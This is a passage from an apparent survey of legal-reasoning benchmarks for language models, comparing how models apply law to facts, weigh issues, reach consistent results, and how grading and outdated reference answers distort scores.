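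A missing citation can also make an answer look less accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues give the example of an answer about a car that secures three debts. The answer correctly ranks the repairer's lien first, the registered mortgage second and the later pledge third. Their judge gave it 26 points for this order and two of the reasons behind it. The judge gave it no points on three criteria that also required article numbers from the Chinese Civil Code, although the answer stated most of the rules in those criteria.

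Under Chen and colleagues' guidelines, a criterion should not combine citing a provision with other requirements, but these three do. If many criteria follow this pattern, a model that knows the rules but seldom gives article numbers will get a low score for legal accuracy. This could partly explain why GPT-5.2 scored 38 percent on legal accuracy, 26 points lower than on reasoning. Comparing its scores with and without an instruction to cite articles would show how large the effect is.

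### Applying the rule to the facts

The Japanese experts could add comments to their marks, and they did so for 104 answers. Choi and colleagues counted the recurring complaints.

| Complaint | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format, such as bullet fragments | 28% (10 of 36) | 6% (2 of 32) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Missing or incorrect statutes | not reported | 34% (11 of 32) | 17% (6 of 36) |
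| Weak application to the facts | 36% (13 of 36) | 31% (10 of 32) | 28% (10 of 36) |

Sample answers seem to have taught the models what an examination answer looks like, and statutes seem to have helped them cite the right law, but neither did much to help them apply the law to the facts. This makes sense, because a statute sets out what has to be true but not which facts in a long story prove it.

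However, the numbers are small, so the fall in complaints about statutes, from 11 of 32 to 6 of 36, could be due to chance. Comments were also optional, so an answer may have applied the law badly without drawing a complaint about it.

The German results suggest that newer models still have this problem. Hardly any of their solutions to the journal cases had a short or missing subsumption; far more often, the subsumption was present but inadequate. Nagl and colleagues call a solution "long but shallow" if it runs to more than 2,000 words but earns at most half of the points for both subsumption and emphasis. One in five solutions by the leading commercial models fit this description.

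Instructions alone do not prevent the reasoning from breaking down. Nagl and colleagues told the models to put the concrete facts of the case under each legal requirement, and that the quality of the argument mattered more than its length. Fan and colleagues gave similar instructions for the multiple-choice questions in *LEXAM*, with separate steps for the facts, the issue, the rule and its application.

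### Weighing what matters

An answer about the letters needs only one sentence to say that the seller made an offer. It should concentrate on when the withdrawal and the acceptance took effect.

Nagl and colleagues also asked for this kind of emphasis and warned the models not to pad their answers. The share of "long but shallow" solutions suggests that the leading models often followed neither instruction. But the comparison between groups of models is misleading, because only solutions of more than 2,000 words can count as "long but shallow".

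Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,800 words on the journal cases and GPT-5.4 about 2,650. Llama 4 averaged about 700, so its solutions were almost never long enough to qualify, however shallow they were. Its low reasoning score suggests that it had at least as much trouble with the substance. The leading models' higher rate therefore shows that they tend to write at length when they weigh issues badly, not that they are worse at weighing them.

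*LEXRUBRIC* would probably miss this fault because it has no dimension for emphasis and a longer answer has more chances to meet each of its yes-or-no criteria. The German judge scores emphasis directly but must infer the right emphasis from the reference solution and the facts.

### Reaching a consistent result

Sometimes a model argues well and then gives an answer that does not follow. In the case of the letters, it might find that the buyer accepted before the withdrawal arrived and still conclude there was no contract.

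Only 34 of the 6,959 long German solutions combined a right result with weak subsumption or a wrong result with sound subsumption. Such mismatches were more common in *BenGER*'s 531 short questions, which require a yes or no and a brief reason. The 12 models gave 6,365 answers, of which 1,541 had the wrong decision. The judge considered the subsumption sound in 222 of those 1,541, or 14 percent. Among the leading commercial models, the share was about 23 percent.

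The format of the short questions may have caused some of these mismatches. Nagl and colleagues asked for the decision first and the reasons second. A model that does not work through the problem before writing therefore has to answer "yes" or "no" before it has set out the argument, which may then support the opposite answer. Asking for the reasons first would show how many of the mismatches remain.

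Other cases may be real disagreements about the law. If the reference answer is "yes" and a model gives sound reasoning for "no", the model's answer may also be defensible. Strong models would produce more of these defensible answers, which could help explain why their wrong decisions came with sound reasoning more often.

The opposite mismatch was less common. The judge found weak subsumption behind 175 of the 4,824 right decisions, or 3.6 percent. That rate is much lower than guessing would produce, though LLM judges tend to overlook weak arguments for right answers.

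### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

A model that has never seen a rule cannot apply it, however well it reasons. Researchers can separate missing legal knowledge from weak reasoning by giving the model the relevant law and measuring how many of the lost marks it recovers.

*Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, 2025) provides the precedents needed for each question. It has 169 essay questions, with 550 precedents and 2,739 rubric items. More than 30 models still fell well short of full marks, especially on the essays, and models built for reasoning consistently did better than their general-purpose counterparts. Gaps in the models' knowledge of case law therefore cannot explain all the errors, though the models may have lacked other knowledge, such as how courts usually interpret a statute.

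In Japan, adding the relevant statutes to the sample answers raised the average mark of the three models by only about 3 points out of 100. Most of that increase came from Claude 3 Opus, which gained 6.7 points, while o3 and GPT-4o gained about one each. Supplying the provisions cited in the reference solution also helped only a little in *GPBam*, the benchmark of long German public-law cases.

These experiments probably overstate how much knowledge of the text alone would help, because giving a candidate the right five statutes also reveals which issues to discuss. If the candidate still scores poorly, the problem is more likely to be in interpreting and applying the law.

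Knowledge of the law matters much more where models were trained on less of it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court cases and graded the answers on the Thai bar examiners' scale. Without a search tool, only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law. With one, 27 models improved and six got worse. Even with search, the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10, and the best open-weight model scored 6.39.

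Fan and colleagues found in *LEXAM* that models scored lower on Swiss law and on questions in German, which may also reflect gaps in knowledge. Many of the Swiss law questions are in German, however, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the language.

More time to reason helps only modestly. Nagl and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before answering. That version scored 4.1 points higher on the short questions and 3.5 points higher on the new German cases, though the latter difference could be due to chance. The model was about 28 points behind the leading ones on the new cases, so the extra reasoning closed only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from weaker knowledge, weaker reasoning or both.

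### Errors that may come from the grading

Some apparent errors in the models' reasoning are faults in the marking. In Japan, the average mark was 9 in civil law and 37 in constitutional law. Each subject had only one expert marker, and the civil-law expert may have been stricter, so the low mark does not necessarily show that the models cannot handle contracts and property. A second expert in each subject would have helped to settle this.

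The German judge has instructions to accept defensible alternatives and not to penalize the same mistake twice. Even so, Nagl and colleagues report that its disagreements with human reviewers are mostly about presentation and about results that a solution reaches by a different route from the reference solution. When the route differs, a low mark for the result or the legal basis may mean only that the model took an unexpected approach.

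The reference answer can also be out of date. In one case from *NitiBench+*, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Thai social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that reads the current law will say that the sister can claim the money, and a grader who follows the court's decision will mark that answer wrong.

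Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models either the law in force at the time of the decision or the current text. On 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10. On 331 questions where only the wording had changed, it made no difference. The models therefore lost marks because they applied a different rule, not because the wording was unfamiliar.

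Law examinations carry the same risk. *LEXAM*'s questions date from 2016 to 2023, and its reference answers do not identify which version of a statute they rely on. Since 2023, for example, Swiss law has guaranteed children a smaller share of a parent's estate. A model that applied the new share to an older examination question would state current law correctly but contradict the professor's solution. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk in the Japanese study by telling the models to apply the law in force on the examination date.
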